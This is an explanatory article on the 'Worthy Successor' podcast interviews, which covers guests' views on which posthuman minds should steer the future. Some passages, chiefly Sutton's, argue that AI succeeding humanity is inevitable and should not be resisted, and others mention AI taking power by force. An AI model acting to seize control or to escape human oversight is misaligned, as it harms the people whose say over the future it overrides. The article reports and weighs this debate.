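# The Trajectory's "Worthy Successor" interviews: what guests say should come after humanity

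## The series, its premise and its recurring questions

"Worthy Successor" is a series of long interviews on The Trajectory, a podcast about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work humans do. The host, Daniel Faggella, asks AI researchers, scientists and philosophers what a posthuman intelligence would have to be like to deserve to steer the future in humanity's place. A posthuman intelligence here is a mind, artificial or descended from humans, with abilities far beyond those of people today. The series began on 26 July 2024 with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. By 22 May 2026, when Faggella released an interview with Benjamin Bratton, a philosopher of technology, it had reached thirty episodes.

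Faggella founded Emerj, a firm that does market research on AI, and heads its research. In *AI After Us*, recorded in January 2026, the journalist Robert Wright (2026) talked with Faggella about an earlier interest in positive psychology, the study of what makes lives go well, and how it led to AI.

The Trajectory podcast is a little older than its "Worthy Successor" series. Podm8, a podcast directory, dates the podcast's five-minute introduction to 7 March 2024. The first series, "AGI Destinations", had five interviews, and "Worthy Successor" followed it. A third series, "AGI Governance", started in November 2024 and had twelve episodes by April 2026. Shorter series cover relations between the United States and China, early experience of AGI, and a conference in Paris. "Worthy Successor" makes up thirty of the fifty-eight episodes that CastFox, another directory, counted in late May 2026.

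In "Worthy Successor", one of the two main series, Faggella asks where intelligence should go after humanity. In the other, "AGI Governance", he asks who should restrain or direct the people building it. The governance interviews are more regular and, unlike "Worthy Successor", include a rating scale. Faggella's show notes, collected in MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast The Trajectory*, list four questions for those guests: how important AGI governance is now on a scale of one to ten, what it should try to do, what it might look like in practice, and what innovators and regulators should do now.

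Faggella seems to have planned a short run, since the notes to episode 6, with the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach in October 2024, call it the "final installment". The series resumed in March 2025 with the biologist Michael Levin, and episodes then came out more often. The first thirteen took thirteen months, and the next seventeen took less than seven months. Bostrom's interview lasted 38 minutes. Nearly all the others run between 75 and 135 minutes, though the one with the futurist John Smart lasted 226 minutes.

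### The premise

Faggella starts by predicting, in the notes to the episode *Benjamin Bratton*, that AGI and the merger of people with machines will "radically expand the process of life beyond humanity". He then asks how to secure a good course for future life. This question already concerns life as a whole. Someone who cared only about human beings could accept the prediction and ask a different question.

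Faggella borrows the word *potentia* from the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza and uses it for the powers by which living things persist and act, such as a shell, a sense of smell, language and science. He wants these powers to expand. Humans have a great many of them, but earlier forms of life did not exhaust the possibilities, and there is no particular reason to think that humans have. If moral value grows with these powers, humanity is only one stage in that growth, and a later mind could matter more. Much of the argument depends on that condition, since a being can be more capable than another without obviously counting for more.

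Faggella then reaches his definition in the essay "A Worthy Successor: The Purpose of AGI", which most of the show notes cite. A worthy successor is a posthuman intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that one would prefer it, rather than humanity, to determine the future of life. The definition concerns control, so a succession could leave humans alive and well, or could leave none. It also depends on a preference but doesn't specify the basis for that preference. This makes it usable as an interview question, because guests have to supply their own standard.

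Faggella's own standard has two parts, consciousness and autopoiesis. Consciousness means having experiences, and it ensures that the future contains somebody for whom things can matter. Autopoiesis is a term from biology for the way a living system continually produces itself. Faggella extends it to a mind's capacity to keep developing new powers and new kinds of experience, which keeps *potentia* growing.

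These traits also determine which successions would be bad, a topic Wright discussed for part of the conversation. By Faggella's standard, it would be a disaster if an AI took over the planet and ran it brilliantly but experienced nothing. A conscious AI that settled into one unchanging state would fail too, even if the state were pleasant. The worst outcome on this view goes beyond human extinction to the end of the whole process that produced humans and might have produced more.

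AI successionism is the view that AI should succeed humanity, and the name comes mostly from its critics. Wright raised the word with Faggella early on and later compared it with accelerationism, which holds that technical progress should go faster. The label fits Faggella with a qualification, since Faggella wants something to succeed humanity eventually, but only something worthy. A person can hold that view while opposing every AGI project now under way. Faggella's interest in governance is consistent with this position. "Potentia and Potestas", another essay cited in the notes to Bratton's episode, compares Spinoza's word for the power to act with the word for power over others. Its subtitle refers to a "Goldilocks Zone" of AGI governance, presumably neither too much nor too little.

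### What Faggella asks

From the podcast's launch, Faggella attached three standing questions to most episodes outside the governance series. In the notes to the first Worthy Successor interview, *Nick Bostrom*, he asks who the power players in AGI are and what their incentives are; what kind of posthuman future we are moving towards, or should be; and what we should do about it.

"Worthy Successor" mostly expands on the second question. It asks what kinds of posthuman intelligence would deserve to steer the future, and guests can answer by listing traits, describing a good future, or disputing that anything could deserve that role. The other two questions help keep the discussion practical, since an account of the ideal successor is of limited use if the companies building AGI have no incentive to aim at it. By the end of 2025, Faggella had replaced the three questions in the notes with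 the single question about a good trajectory for future life.

Several follow-up questions recur across the interviews. One is whether a successor must be conscious, and how anyone would know. The philosopher Susan Schneider spent much of an interview on the difference between being conscious and talking convincingly about it. Another is whether evolution has a direction. Smart and the complexity theorist Francis Heylighen both discuss meta-system transitions, jumps at which a new level of organisation appears, as when cells or brains first arose. If AGI is the next such jump, succession looks less like a choice and more like something to handle well. A third is what place humans would have. In the notes on *The Trajectory*'s Apple page, Faggella describes talking with the philosopher Luciano Floridi about sharing an environment with new kinds of agents, and with the biologist David Sloan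 Wilson about humanity as a steward of evolution. Wright asked Faggella some of the same questions, including whether it matters if an AI is sentient, meaning able to feel good or bad, and whether AI will have any use for humans.

### The Intelligence Trajectory Political Matrix

Before the series began, Faggella had a three-by-three grid for sorting opinions about AGI, called the Intelligence Trajectory Political Matrix. The hosts of the London Futurists podcast came across it in a talk he gave at the Beneficial General Intelligence summit in Panama City.

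One axis is about the destination. John Koetsier's *After AGI with Dan Faggella* gives its three positions as preservation, progression and ascension. Roughly, preservation means keeping humanity much as it is, progression means letting AI and human abilities advance while humans stay in charge, and ascension means going on to posthuman intelligence. The other axis is about the route. It runs from control (tight restrictions on who may build AGI) through collaboration (joint work among those building it) to openness (open development in which anybody can take part). The two axes are independent, so a person may want posthuman minds and also strict control over how they come about, and two people who both favour regulation may want it for opposite ends.

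The central question of "Worthy Successor" belongs to the ascension part of the grid. Guests who would put themselves under preservation or progression have to adopt the ascension view for the sake of argument, or refuse to.

Faggella linked to the matrix in the notes for all five "AGI Destinations" interviews and for Bostrom's, then began linking to the essay on worthy successors instead. The titles of the first series give a rough idea of where some early guests stood. The interview with Dileep George, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is titled "Keep Strong AI as a Tool, Not a Successor", which rules out ascension. The interview with Ben Goertzel, who has worked on AGI for decades, is titled "Regulating AGI May Do More Harm Than Good", which suggests the open end of the other axis. George and Goertzel did not choose these positions on the matrix, which are inferred from the titles. Goertzel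 returned as a guest in "Worthy Successor" two years later.

### The episodes and how far they compare

The dates below come from Podm8 for the first thirteen episodes and from CastFox for the rest.

| No. | Guest | Field | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nick Bostrom | Philosophy | 26 Jul 2024 |
| 2 | Richard Sutton | Reinforcement learning | 9 Aug 2024 |
| 3 | Anders Sandberg | Computational neuroscience, futures research | 23 Aug 2024 |
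| 4 | Scott Aaronson | Theoretical computer science | 13 Sep 2024 |
| 5 | Jeff Hawkins | Brain theory and AI | 11 Oct 2024 |
| 6 | Joscha Bach | Cognitive science and AI | 25 Oct 2024 |
| 7 | Michael Levin | Developmental biology | 14 Mar 2025 |
| 8 | Richard Ngo | AGI research | 25 Apr 2025 |
| 9 | Kristian Rönn | Technology entrepreneurship | 23 May 2025 |
| 10 | Peter Singer | Moral philosophy | 20 Jun 2025 |
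| 11 | Emmett Shear | Technology entrepreneurship, AI alignment | 18 Jul 2025 |
| 12 | Martin Rees | Cosmology and astrophysics | 1 Aug 2025 |
| 13 | Ed Boyden | Neuroscience | 22 Aug 2025 |
| 14 | Blaise Agüera y Arcas | AI research | 31 Oct 2025 |
| 15 | Joe Carlsmith | Philosophy, AI alignment | 14 Nov 2025 |
| 16 | Robin Hanson | Economics | 28 Nov 2025 |
| 17 | Michael Johnson | Consciousness research | 12 Dec 2025 |
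| 18 | David Sloan Wilson | Evolutionary biology | 26 Dec 2025 |
| 19 | Brian Thomas Swimme | Cosmology, philosophy of science | 9 Jan 2026 |
| 20 | Susan Schneider | Philosophy of mind | 23 Jan 2026 |
| 21 | John Smart | Futures studies | 30 Jan 2026 |
| 22 | Stephen Wolfram | Computation and complexity | 13 Feb 2026 |
| 23 | Francis Heylighen | Evolution and complexity | 27 Feb 2026 |
| 24 | Weaver Weinbaum | Philosophy and engineering of intelligence | 6 Mar 2026 |
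| 25 | Luciano Floridi | Digital ethics | 13 Mar 2026 |
| 26 | Ben Goertzel | AGI research | 20 Mar 2026 |
| 27 | Lee Spector | Evolutionary computation | 17 Apr 2026 |
| 28 | Vincent C. Müller | Ethics of AI | 24 Apr 2026 |
| 29 | Terrence Deacon | Cognitive science and anthropology | 8 May 2026 |
| 30 | Benjamin Bratton | Philosophy of technology | 22 May 2026 |

(Alignment, in two of the rows, is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals or values its makers intend.)

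The guests are not a representative sample, because Faggella chooses them from people willing to spend an hour or two on a question most of their colleagues would never take up. Theorists of evolution and complexity are heavily represented, especially from late 2025, and Schneider is the only woman. Faggella also interviewed several of the best-known opponents of building AGI soon on the podcast, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Connor Leahy, but he did so for "AGI Governance", so their absence here doesn't indicate how many people share their view.

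Faggella also changed how he described the series. For the first three episodes he said it was about "the preferable and non-preferable futures humanity might strive towards", which is almost word for word the description of "AGI Destinations". From the fourth episode on, he said it was about the posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". The later wording presupposes that some do, so the earlier wording gave guests more room to describe a future in which nothing succeeds humanity.

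The titles also need careful reading, because Faggella writes them. Martin Rees's episode is titled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside", which sounds like a settled position but condenses more than an hour of conversation. Faggella put "successor" in quotation marks in the titles for Carlsmith and Wolfram, neither of whom accepted the term quite as he presented it. There are also small mistakes in the episode notes, where Sandberg's episode is listed as the second when it is the third.

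The conversations are open-ended. One guest may spend forty minutes on consciousness while another hardly mentions it, and a guest who doesn't raise a point hasn't necessarily rejected it. The reasons guests give and the conditions they state outright can be compared, but a percentage of guests "in favour of succession" would mean very little.

### The symposium

Faggella also used the name for a symposium in San Francisco in June 2025, at a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* (2025), in Today's General Counsel, reports that about a hundred people attended. Faggella said he held it because the big labs know AGI is likely to end humanity but keep quiet, since "the incentives don't permit it", according to Futurism's *Perchance to Dream*, which cites a report in Wired. Press interest in the idea of succession has continued.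 Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) opens with Brad Carson, a former congressman who opposes the idea, exclaiming that AI should be a tool for human flourishing. Carson appeared on The Trajectory in October 2025, in its series on the United States and China.

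## Guests who would accept a successor, and their conditions

Several of Faggella's guests accept that another kind of mind could rightly take over from humanity, but they disagree about what would make it fit to do so. Suppose a system is far better than any human at science, engineering and politics but has no experiences, including pleasure and pain. Faggella would not call it worthy, because consciousness is one of the two traits he requires. The moral philosopher Peter Singer would almost certainly reject it too, and so would the cosmologist Martin Rees, if the title of his episode is accurate. Jeff Hawkins, Joscha Bach and Richard Sutton have each described the future in terms that this system could satisfy, although Bach has reasons to doubt that anyone could build it.

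The evidence for these views is uneven. For Singer, Hawkins and Bach, the show notes contain a condition only in Faggella's episode titles. Their reasons come from other interviews and writing, usually in response to a slightly different question.

### Joy and consciousness

Faggella's *Optimizing the Future for Joy, and the Exploration of the Good* takes its title from Singer's answer that a good future would have a great deal of joy in it, and its inhabitants would keep working out what is good. Singer is a utilitarian, meaning that he judges actions by how much good they do for everyone they affect. He argues for animals on the grounds that if pain is bad, it is bad for whoever feels it, whatever their species. The same argument applies to machines. A posthuman mind that could feel joy would count for as much as a human with equal joy, and one that could feel vastly more might count for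 more.

Singer came close to saying this about aliens in a conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen (2023), when he explained why he might side with them over humans. But aliens who turned up would already have lives that could go well or badly, whereas an unbuilt machine has no interests yet. The case for building a successor therefore also requires the view that creating happy beings is good in itself, and utilitarians disagree about that.

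National Review, in a hostile opinion piece, reported Singer's view that ChatGPT was not sentient but that an AI which became sentient should have some moral status. The writer saw this as the result of denying that human life has value in itself. Singer and the writer do disagree about that, but people's suffering during a succession would still count in full for Singer, so an AI that took power by killing people would have enormous harm to make up for. The problem for Singer is that a sufficiently joyful successor could in principle do so.

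The system that feels nothing might still look after humans and animals very well, but then all the value would lie in their lives and none in its own. Singer and Faggella agree on this, but they would probably disagree about a planet of minds that had reached a deeply happy condition and stayed there. Faggella counts that as a failure, whereas for a utilitarian the growth of new powers matters only if it makes lives better. The phrase "exploration of the good" in the title brings their views closer, since minds that are still exploring have not stayed in one condition.

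Rees wants a successor to be conscious but doesn't specifically ask for joy. In *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, Faggella describes Rees's belief that humanity is a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new sort of intelligent design, in which artificial minds build their own successors. By Faggella's account, Rees thinks the tragedy would be wasting the chance of "a vastly more diverse and potent future", rather than losing our species.

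Years earlier, Rees said in an interview quoted by Mind Matters (2018) that Darwinian selection needs a few thousand centuries to produce a new species, while technology might do it in a few centuries. In another interview, with the University of Cambridge, he thought it quite likely that machines would take over within a few centuries and then have billions of years ahead of them. Organic intelligence, he said, would be "a thin sliver" between early life and the era of machines.

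All this is a forecast, and in both interviews Rees treated consciousness as a separate question. He told Cambridge that most people would call it an emergent property, one that appears once a system is complex enough, but that it might belong only to "the wet intelligence we have within our skulls". If consciousness comes with complexity, a complex enough successor could not be unfeeling, and Rees's condition would be met more or less automatically. No electronic successor could meet it if consciousness needs flesh and blood. Humans would have to find out which is true before stepping aside, and Susan Schneider, another guest, doubts that conversation with a machine could settle it.

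People could not avoid the problem by uploading their minds to the machines, either. Rees asked whether you would be happy to die once a computer held a copy of your brain, and which copy would be you if there were several.

Rees may be the guest closest to Faggella, though the phrase "diverse and potent" sounds so much like Faggella that it is hard to tell whose emphasis it is. Consciousness alone is a weak condition, because a conscious machine could be miserable, cruel or stuck in one state forever. Singer's standard counts against misery and cruelty, and Faggella's excludes a machine that never changes, but the title of Rees's episode excludes none of the three.

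### Knowledge and long games

Jeff Hawkins founded Numenta, a company that studies the brain to build AI. In *Building a Knowledge-Preserving AGI to Live Beyond Us*, Faggella says Hawkins's condition for accepting a successor is that knowledge survives. This condition comes from the last part of Hawkins's book *A Thousand Brains* (2021). The book is mostly about the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, but Hawkins told a neuroscience podcast that it ends with the future of humanity in an age of intelligent machines.

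In *The Thousand Brains Theory of Intelligence*, the podcaster Lex Fridman summarises the argument that people should look for a way to preserve their knowledge long after they are gone, because everything human civilisation has learned and made would be lost if it destroyed itself. Hawkins contrasts knowledge with genes in the book and thinks knowledge is the better thing to pass on. An archive in space would partly achieve this, but an AGI could do more because it could understand the knowledge and add to it.

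This condition would rule out a successor that discarded human knowledge, however clever it was. It would allow one that felt nothing, since a mind can store and extend knowledge without enjoying it. Hawkins has long argued that intelligence does not need the drives and emotions that older parts of the human brain supply. But if knowledge matters because somebody may one day understand it and care about it, the condition also requires a conscious being. If knowledge matters in itself, a universe that preserved it with nobody left to understand it would be a success. Faggella could not accept that, and he would also want a successor to develop powers that owe nothing to human learning.

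Joscha Bach instead considers how long an agent can keep going. Faggella's *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games* gives no condition beyond the phrase "the longest games", but Bach had already used the idea in a 2023 conversation with Fridman, *Life, Intelligence, Consciousness, AI & the Future of Humans*. His example was cancer, which plays a shorter game than the body it grows in. Cancer cells multiply fast and do better than their neighbours for a while, but they kill the body that feeds them. In a healthy body, each cell gives up some growth so that the whole lasts longer. An agent playing the longest possible game would likewise protect whatever it depended on, as far ahead as it could see.

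Bach thinks people form larger agents much as cells form bodies. In *EP 334 Worldviews Joscha Bach*, he described humans to the podcaster Jim Rutt as "multicellular at the next level" and used the word "God" for the best result that agents could reach by acting together, which he regards as the ultimate source of meaning. On this view, a person's purposes get their meaning from something larger and longer-lasting than the person, which need not be made only of humans. In The Inside View's *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI*, he discussed aligning with the agent that plays the longest game and caring equally for actual children and "mindchildren", the minds that people build.

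An AI that stripped the planet for some fixed goal and then ran out of resources would fail Bach's test of endurance. Human civilisation might fail it too. But lasting a long time is not obviously the same as being good, and a tyranny that never fell would pass. Bach could answer that tyrannies waste the cooperation they need, but that is a prediction about which societies survive, and it might be wrong. Faggella wants growth, while Bach wants endurance. The two often go together, since a system that can't adapt tends not to last, but a successor might also survive by changing as little as possible.

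Bach's position on the unfeeling system is the most complicated of the five. With Rutt, he treated intelligence and consciousness as largely separate, and gave the Waymo driverless car as an example of high intelligence without consciousness. *AGI and Consciousness*, a summary of his views posted on the forum LessWrong, however, stresses that consciousness allows efficient intelligent agents to form, so understanding it is the key to building AGI. He also suggested to Rutt that consciousness is like the consensus algorithm of a blockchain, by which many separate computers agree on a single record. This helps connect the two views, since a car that only drives may not need its parts to agree in this way, while a general agent with plans stretching over centuries might. If so, Bach would expect an unfeeling successor to be hard to build, or to lose to conscious rivals. But if one did appear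 and played well, the longest-game condition would give no reason to reject it.

### Sutton and the question of control

Richard Sutton pioneered reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. When he recorded The Trajectory's *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place* (2024), he worked at the University of Alberta and at Keen Technologies, an AGI company. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he has since co-founded Oak Lab with a former student to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. Sutton expects this kind of mind to take over.

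Sutton asks almost nothing of the successor itself. His conditions concern how minds treat each other, and he favours decentralisation and cooperation over control. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his argument that treating powerful AI systems as mere slaves would be unethical and that humans should not resist the rise of AI.

Sutton gave the fullest statement of the argument in September 2025, speaking to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton*. His argument has four steps. First, no government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and there is no consensus on how to run the world. Second, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. Third, they won't stop at the human level. Fourth, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time. Sutton concludes that succession to AI, or to humans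 augmented by AI, is inevitable.

Patel accepted all four steps. The last is the easiest to doubt, since the cleverest people don't usually run countries, and laws and institutions strongly influence who gets power. States have also agreed to limit some weapons without a world government. Even if the argument shows that a successor will come, it doesn't show that the successor will be worthy.

Sutton gives other reasons for that. He argues that understanding intelligence would complete something people have tried to do for thousands of years. It would also mark the fourth great stage of the universe, which went from dust to stars, then to planets, then to life, and is now moving to designed things. Living things are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Designed minds could be understood and then deliberately changed, and could design further minds. Sutton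 said it is "our choice" whether to see them as offspring or as strangers.

Patel did not find kinship very reassuring, since the Nazis were human too and people would worry about handing power to a future generation of them. Sutton answered that most people have never had much say over atom bombs or nation states, and that how people feel about change depends on how good they think things are now. He thinks they are "pretty bad". Patel replied that someone unhappy with the tsar in 1900s Russia should still have asked what kind of revolution was being proposed. He suggested giving AIs robust values, as parents do with children, and Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to give. But Sutton then accepted one principle, that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people.

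This is the nearest thing to a reply to Liron Shapira, who used his podcast, Doom Debates, to criticise Sutton's interview with Faggella. Shapira's general case, in *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity* (2026), is that "godlike" superintelligence is coming soon, that nobody will align the first such systems, and that even if somebody did, the equilibrium would be lethal. The last claim is the most awkward for Sutton, because getting each AI's values right would not be enough if competition among many of them left humans with nothing to live on. The readings Shapira attached include an essay by the economist Robin Hanson on the "dream time", an era of slack before resources tighten, which suggests how this might happen.

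Sutton and Shapira both think superintelligence will come, and Sutton's own fourth step is that resources will flow to the most intelligent. Sutton told Patel that humans should not feel entitled just because they were here first, and that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way. This argument is about what humans may demand and doesn't answer Shapira's question, which is whether they would survive. The voluntary principle comes closer, but it is hard to reconcile with inevitability, because if power will move to AIs whatever anybody wants, people can consent to some of the details at most.

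Sutton also warned that an AI might send out copies of itself to learn things, and that what they brought back could contain viruses or hidden goals and destroy the mind that absorbed it. This danger makes cooperation look harder, because if an AI can't safely trust its own copies, it is not clear why many unrelated AIs should find it easy to trust each other, let alone humans.

Nothing in the four steps requires a successor to feel anything, so Sutton would expect our example to take power and gives no reason to stop it. His objection to slavery fits less well, since it is hard to see how making a system with no experiences serve us could wrong it. That part of his view seems to assume that AIs will have interests of their own. He and Hawkins also want different things. Sutton told Patel that AlphaZero improved on its predecessor AlphaGo because it used no human knowledge and learned entirely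 from experience. A successor built the same way might have little use for what Hawkins wants to save. Sutton disagrees with Faggella on a more basic point. Faggella asks which successor we should prefer and wants governance that would help us get it, while Sutton doubts that we ever had a choice.

### Variety and open-ended growth

Anders Sandberg, Michael Levin, Weaver Weinbaum and Ben Goertzel put more weight on the range of minds than on the character of any single one. Faggella called Sandberg's episode "Blooming the Space of Intelligence and Value", which suggests a future with new things worth caring about as well as new kinds of mind. The title of Levin's episode refers to "new paradigms" of intelligence. Levin studies how groups of cells solve problems without a brain, such as rebuilding a missing body part. Someone who finds intelligence in groups of cells has little reason to rank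 future minds by how much they resemble us.

Weinbaum is more explicit in his published work, where he describes "open-ended intelligence" as a process in which agents and their goals keep forming, as opposed to skill at reaching a goal fixed in advance. An AI that perfectly pursued one unchanging goal would still fall short of this. Of the thirteen guests here, these four are probably closest to Faggella's second trait, a mind's capacity to keep developing.

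Faggella's notes to the Goertzel episode describe a decentralised "primordial soup" of AGI systems and Goertzel's belief that cooperation among diverse intelligences may outcompete centralised, adversarial ones. If he is right, variety will persist without anyone enforcing it. Otherwise, one centralised system could absorb the rest, and preventing that would take the kind of central authority Goertzel distrusts. Even very different systems could all feel nothing, so anyone who cares about experience has to add consciousness as a separate condition, as Faggella does.

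### Succession as a stage of evolution

Brian Swimme, John Smart, Francis Heylighen and Lee Spector set succession within a much longer history. Their work outside the series shows that this history gives some reason to expect a successor. Welcoming one also requires a belief about what is good, which the four provide to differing degrees.

Swimme goes furthest, telling the history of the universe, from the first particles to human beings, as a single story of growing creativity. Anyone who values that creativity has a reason to want the story to continue after us, but listeners must either already value it or accept Swimme's view that it is valuable. Smart distinguishes evolution, which is unpredictable, from development, which follows a likely course, as an embryo does, and he argues that the universe has both. If advanced AI belongs to development, it should arise on many planets with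 intelligent life. It could still be bad for those living there, just as ageing is a predictable part of development that few people want.

Heylighen is more concerned with what happens to the parts of a larger system. Besides the meta-system transitions he discussed with Faggella, he has worked on the idea of a "global brain", in which people and machines connected by the internet come to act as one intelligence. Humans would be part of this successor rather than replaced by it. Whether they should welcome this depends on the terms. A cell in a body gets food and protection, but it loses most of its independence, and the body kills off cells it no longer needs.

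Spector works in evolutionary computation, where a researcher generates many variants of a program, tests them, keeps the best and repeats the process. The results can surprise the researcher, but the researcher chose the test. In nature the only test is survival and reproduction, and parasites have passed it as well as brains have. A successor that passed that test would be good at lasting, which might satisfy Bach, but it could feel nothing.

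## Guests who want a future that keeps human beings and human values

Several of Faggella's guests want more from the future than joy, knowledge and endurance, which could all survive in a world with no people. They accept that greater minds than ours may come, but they want human beings to have a place in the future, or they want its values to descend recognisably from ours. One of these wishes could be met without the other. A machine might look after every human alive while pursuing goals that none of them could understand, or it might carry on human values faithfully after the last human had died.

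Scott Aaronson wrote his own account of the argument with Faggella. For the other guests in this section, the evidence from the series is show notes, which give a title and at most a few sentences. Nick Bostrom's reasons come from work outside the series, and part of the case for Joe Carlsmith's view is inferred from Faggella's description of it.

### Bostrom and a share of the future

Faggella's *AGI That Saves Room for Us* gives Bostrom's position only in its title. Faggella (2024) introduced an excerpt on his business podcast by describing successors that go beyond human abilities "while preserving essential human values", which is a slightly different aim from saving room for humans.

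In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), a draft paper separate from the interview, Bostrom explains how humans might keep some room for themselves. He argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning the beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They might be alien civilisations, the operators of a simulation we live in, a god, or superintelligences that humans go on to build. The host may have norms, so Bostrom thinks humanity should make any superintelligence a good "cosmic citizen" that respects those norms and contributes to the whole. He says that caring only about humans and other life on Earth might be "objectionable and unwise". But the norms may also let citizens spend part of the resources they control on their own purposes.

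Succession then need not be all or nothing, because humans could give up control of most of the cosmos and keep a part of it, perhaps a small one. Bostrom observes that we would much rather be certain of one galaxy than have a 1% chance of a hundred. Both options give one galaxy on average, so we must value the first galaxy far more than the later ones. Bostrom calls goals like this resource-satiable. If humans kept one galaxy in ten thousand, greater minds would lose only a ten-thousandth of their resources, and humans might lose little that they wanted. Forethought, a research organisation, has published a similar proposal, in which present values govern the surrounding region of space and distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible.

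Faggella's standard counts against any such bargain. If moral value grows with a mind's powers, leaving a galaxy to humans is a poor use of it. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider a version of this problem in which digital minds have "superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence". According to a forum post, *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, total utilitarianism, which adds up everybody's well-being, would oblige humans to hand over everything to minds that gained more from it, even if humans died out.

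Equal treatment would not save humans either. If a state paid every citizen the same basic income and there were enough digital citizens, the payment would fall below what a human needs to live. Somebody would have to reserve a share for humans and justify giving them more per head than other minds. The best justification is probably uncertainty about whether Faggella is right about value. A small reserve would waste very little if he is right and save most of what people care about if he is wrong.

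But Bostrom's framework makes the reserve less secure. He lists several ways the cosmic norms might weight each party's wishes, including one vote per person, per civilisation or per joule of free energy, and says we should not insist on the one we find fairest. If votes were allocated by free energy, a humanity that kept to one planet would have almost no say. He also does not want room for humans at the expense of everyone else. He told the entrepreneur Vikas Shah that a utopia could not include an oppressed class of digital beings, because "we want it to be good for all kinds of minds".

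### Aaronson and the sea snail

Aaronson cares more about which values survive than about a share of resources. In *My podcast with Dan Faggella*, he traces his main disagreement with Faggella to moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. Faggella argued that an AGI's values would probably be as incomprehensible to us as ours are to a sea snail, and that we need to make peace with that. Aaronson answered that the Golden Rule may be something all thriving civilisations accept, just as they accept that 5 is prime. If our descendants' morality will be utterly alien, he finds it "hard to have any preferences at all" about their future.

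In the comments under the post, Faggella said the Golden Rule was mostly a mammalian thing and probably had no close equivalent in minds thousands of times beyond our own, though he hoped Aaronson was right. Aaronson replied that he had never claimed to be confident in moral realism and only wanted it considered. He compared Faggella's argument to doubting that complex numbers could be fundamental to reality because humans are the only animals that understand them. The Golden Rule, he suggested, might likewise have appeared first among mammals and still hold for everyone.

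This answers the charge that the rule is parochial, but it doesn't explain why a mind would follow it. Knowing that 5 is prime doesn't motivate anyone to act. Animals that live in groups have practical reasons to treat each other well, but a mind that needed nobody might understand the Golden Rule perfectly and still ignore it. Bostrom sees the same difficulty with cosmic norms, since superintelligences would presumably recognise the moral reasons for obeying them but might comply only if they already had moral motives.

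The title of the interview, *AGI That Evolves Our Values Without Replacing Them*, is Faggella's wording, and Aaronson gives no test for distinguishing evolving our values from replacing them. He does say that a theory of truth, however refined, must match common sense when a case is easy, much as general relativity gives the same results as Newton's physics in the situations Newton's physics handles well. Applied to morals, this would let evolved values overturn our views on hard questions and cover matters we have never thought about, as long as they still condemned torturing someone for fun. Values that got the easy cases wrong would be a replacement, even if they developed gradually.

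Gradual change defeats a looser test that only requires each generation to find the next one's values similar to its own. After a thousand tiny steps in one direction, the last generation could be as alien to the first as if there had been a sudden takeover. But if every generation passes on a fixed core, the thousandth still has it. So if some moral truths are fixed, as Aaronson suspects, the line between development and replacement holds over many small steps. Otherwise, the difference is a matter of degree.

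Robin Hanson, another of Faggella's guests, doubts that this problem began with AI. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases a conversation in which the AI researcher Katja Grace says it would be bad if most of the long-term future went to value systems that produced nothing she thought good. Hanson replies that human values have changed a great deal and will keep changing without AI, and asks whether people fear the speed of the change or a different kind of change. That's a fair reply to anyone who assumes values would stand still without AI, but it has less force against Aaronson, who could object to losing the core whoever caused it. Hanson's own episode is titled "A Successor Must be Adaptive", which puts him closer to the guests who would accept a successor on conditions.

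Aaronson attacks "meat chauvinism" and does not defend humans just for being human. He suggests that humans may be special because nobody can copy, predict or rewind a human mind. In the comments he imagines learning that somebody has secretly replaced a loved one with a robot that behaves identically, and that a warehouse holds a thousand copies of it. He might cry if somebody destroyed the last copy, but he would learn to live with the loss of spares. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment, objected that amnesia already rewinds people to some extent without making them any less special. Even if Aaronson is right, his argument applies to anything irreplaceable, including an AI on hardware that nobody could copy and perhaps a great many animals.

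### Carlsmith and the wiser civilisation

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on alignment, spoke to Faggella in a personal capacity while he was an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy. According to his home page, he now works at the AI company Anthropic on the constitution for its model Claude. In *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, Faggella says Carlsmith thinks of the successor as a civilisation guided towards greater wisdom, not as a single entity. AI would be a set of tools that helped people think more clearly, do better philosophy and be truer to what is actually good.

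The show notes do not cover what such a civilisation would decide, but the idea implies that it would have to settle whether to build minds greater than its own, how to tell if they were conscious, what it owed them and how much of the future to give them. It might well choose succession. Carlsmith's view, as Faggella describes it, is about who should make that choice and what condition they should be in when they make it.

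The case for leaving the choice to them is that people who wait can still hand over control later, but may never get it back once they do. Bostrom similarly suggests that humanity could preserve its options for using resources until it knows more about what morality requires. But he counts the deaths of around 60 million people a year among the harms of waiting. He also worries that some pauses would become permanent. A leading developer that paused for six months to check its safety measures would soon have competitors catching up, but a global moratorium might create agencies with an interest in extending it.

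Faggella would probably object that time is short. If AGI arrives before people have grown wise enough, the companies that build it will settle the question by default. The episode notes cite Faggella's essay "Our Final Imperatives", whose subtitle refers to "Humanity's Last Goals at the Dawn of AI". Carlsmith's position implies the reply that AI can also help wisdom grow faster, but that requires people to trust AI tools where they themselves are weakest. On his home page, Carlsmith describes one piece of his work by saying that AIs will face philosophical questions humans can't answer for them, and a tool that answers such questions already influences the future people are trying to choose.

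Bostrom raises another problem for anyone who wants to defer to a later civilisation, which might be better informed but less fair. People who don't yet know how powerful they will be have selfish reasons to favour rules that protect the weak, and those reasons can disappear once they find out. Wisdom in Carlsmith's sense would have to include good character as well as knowledge.

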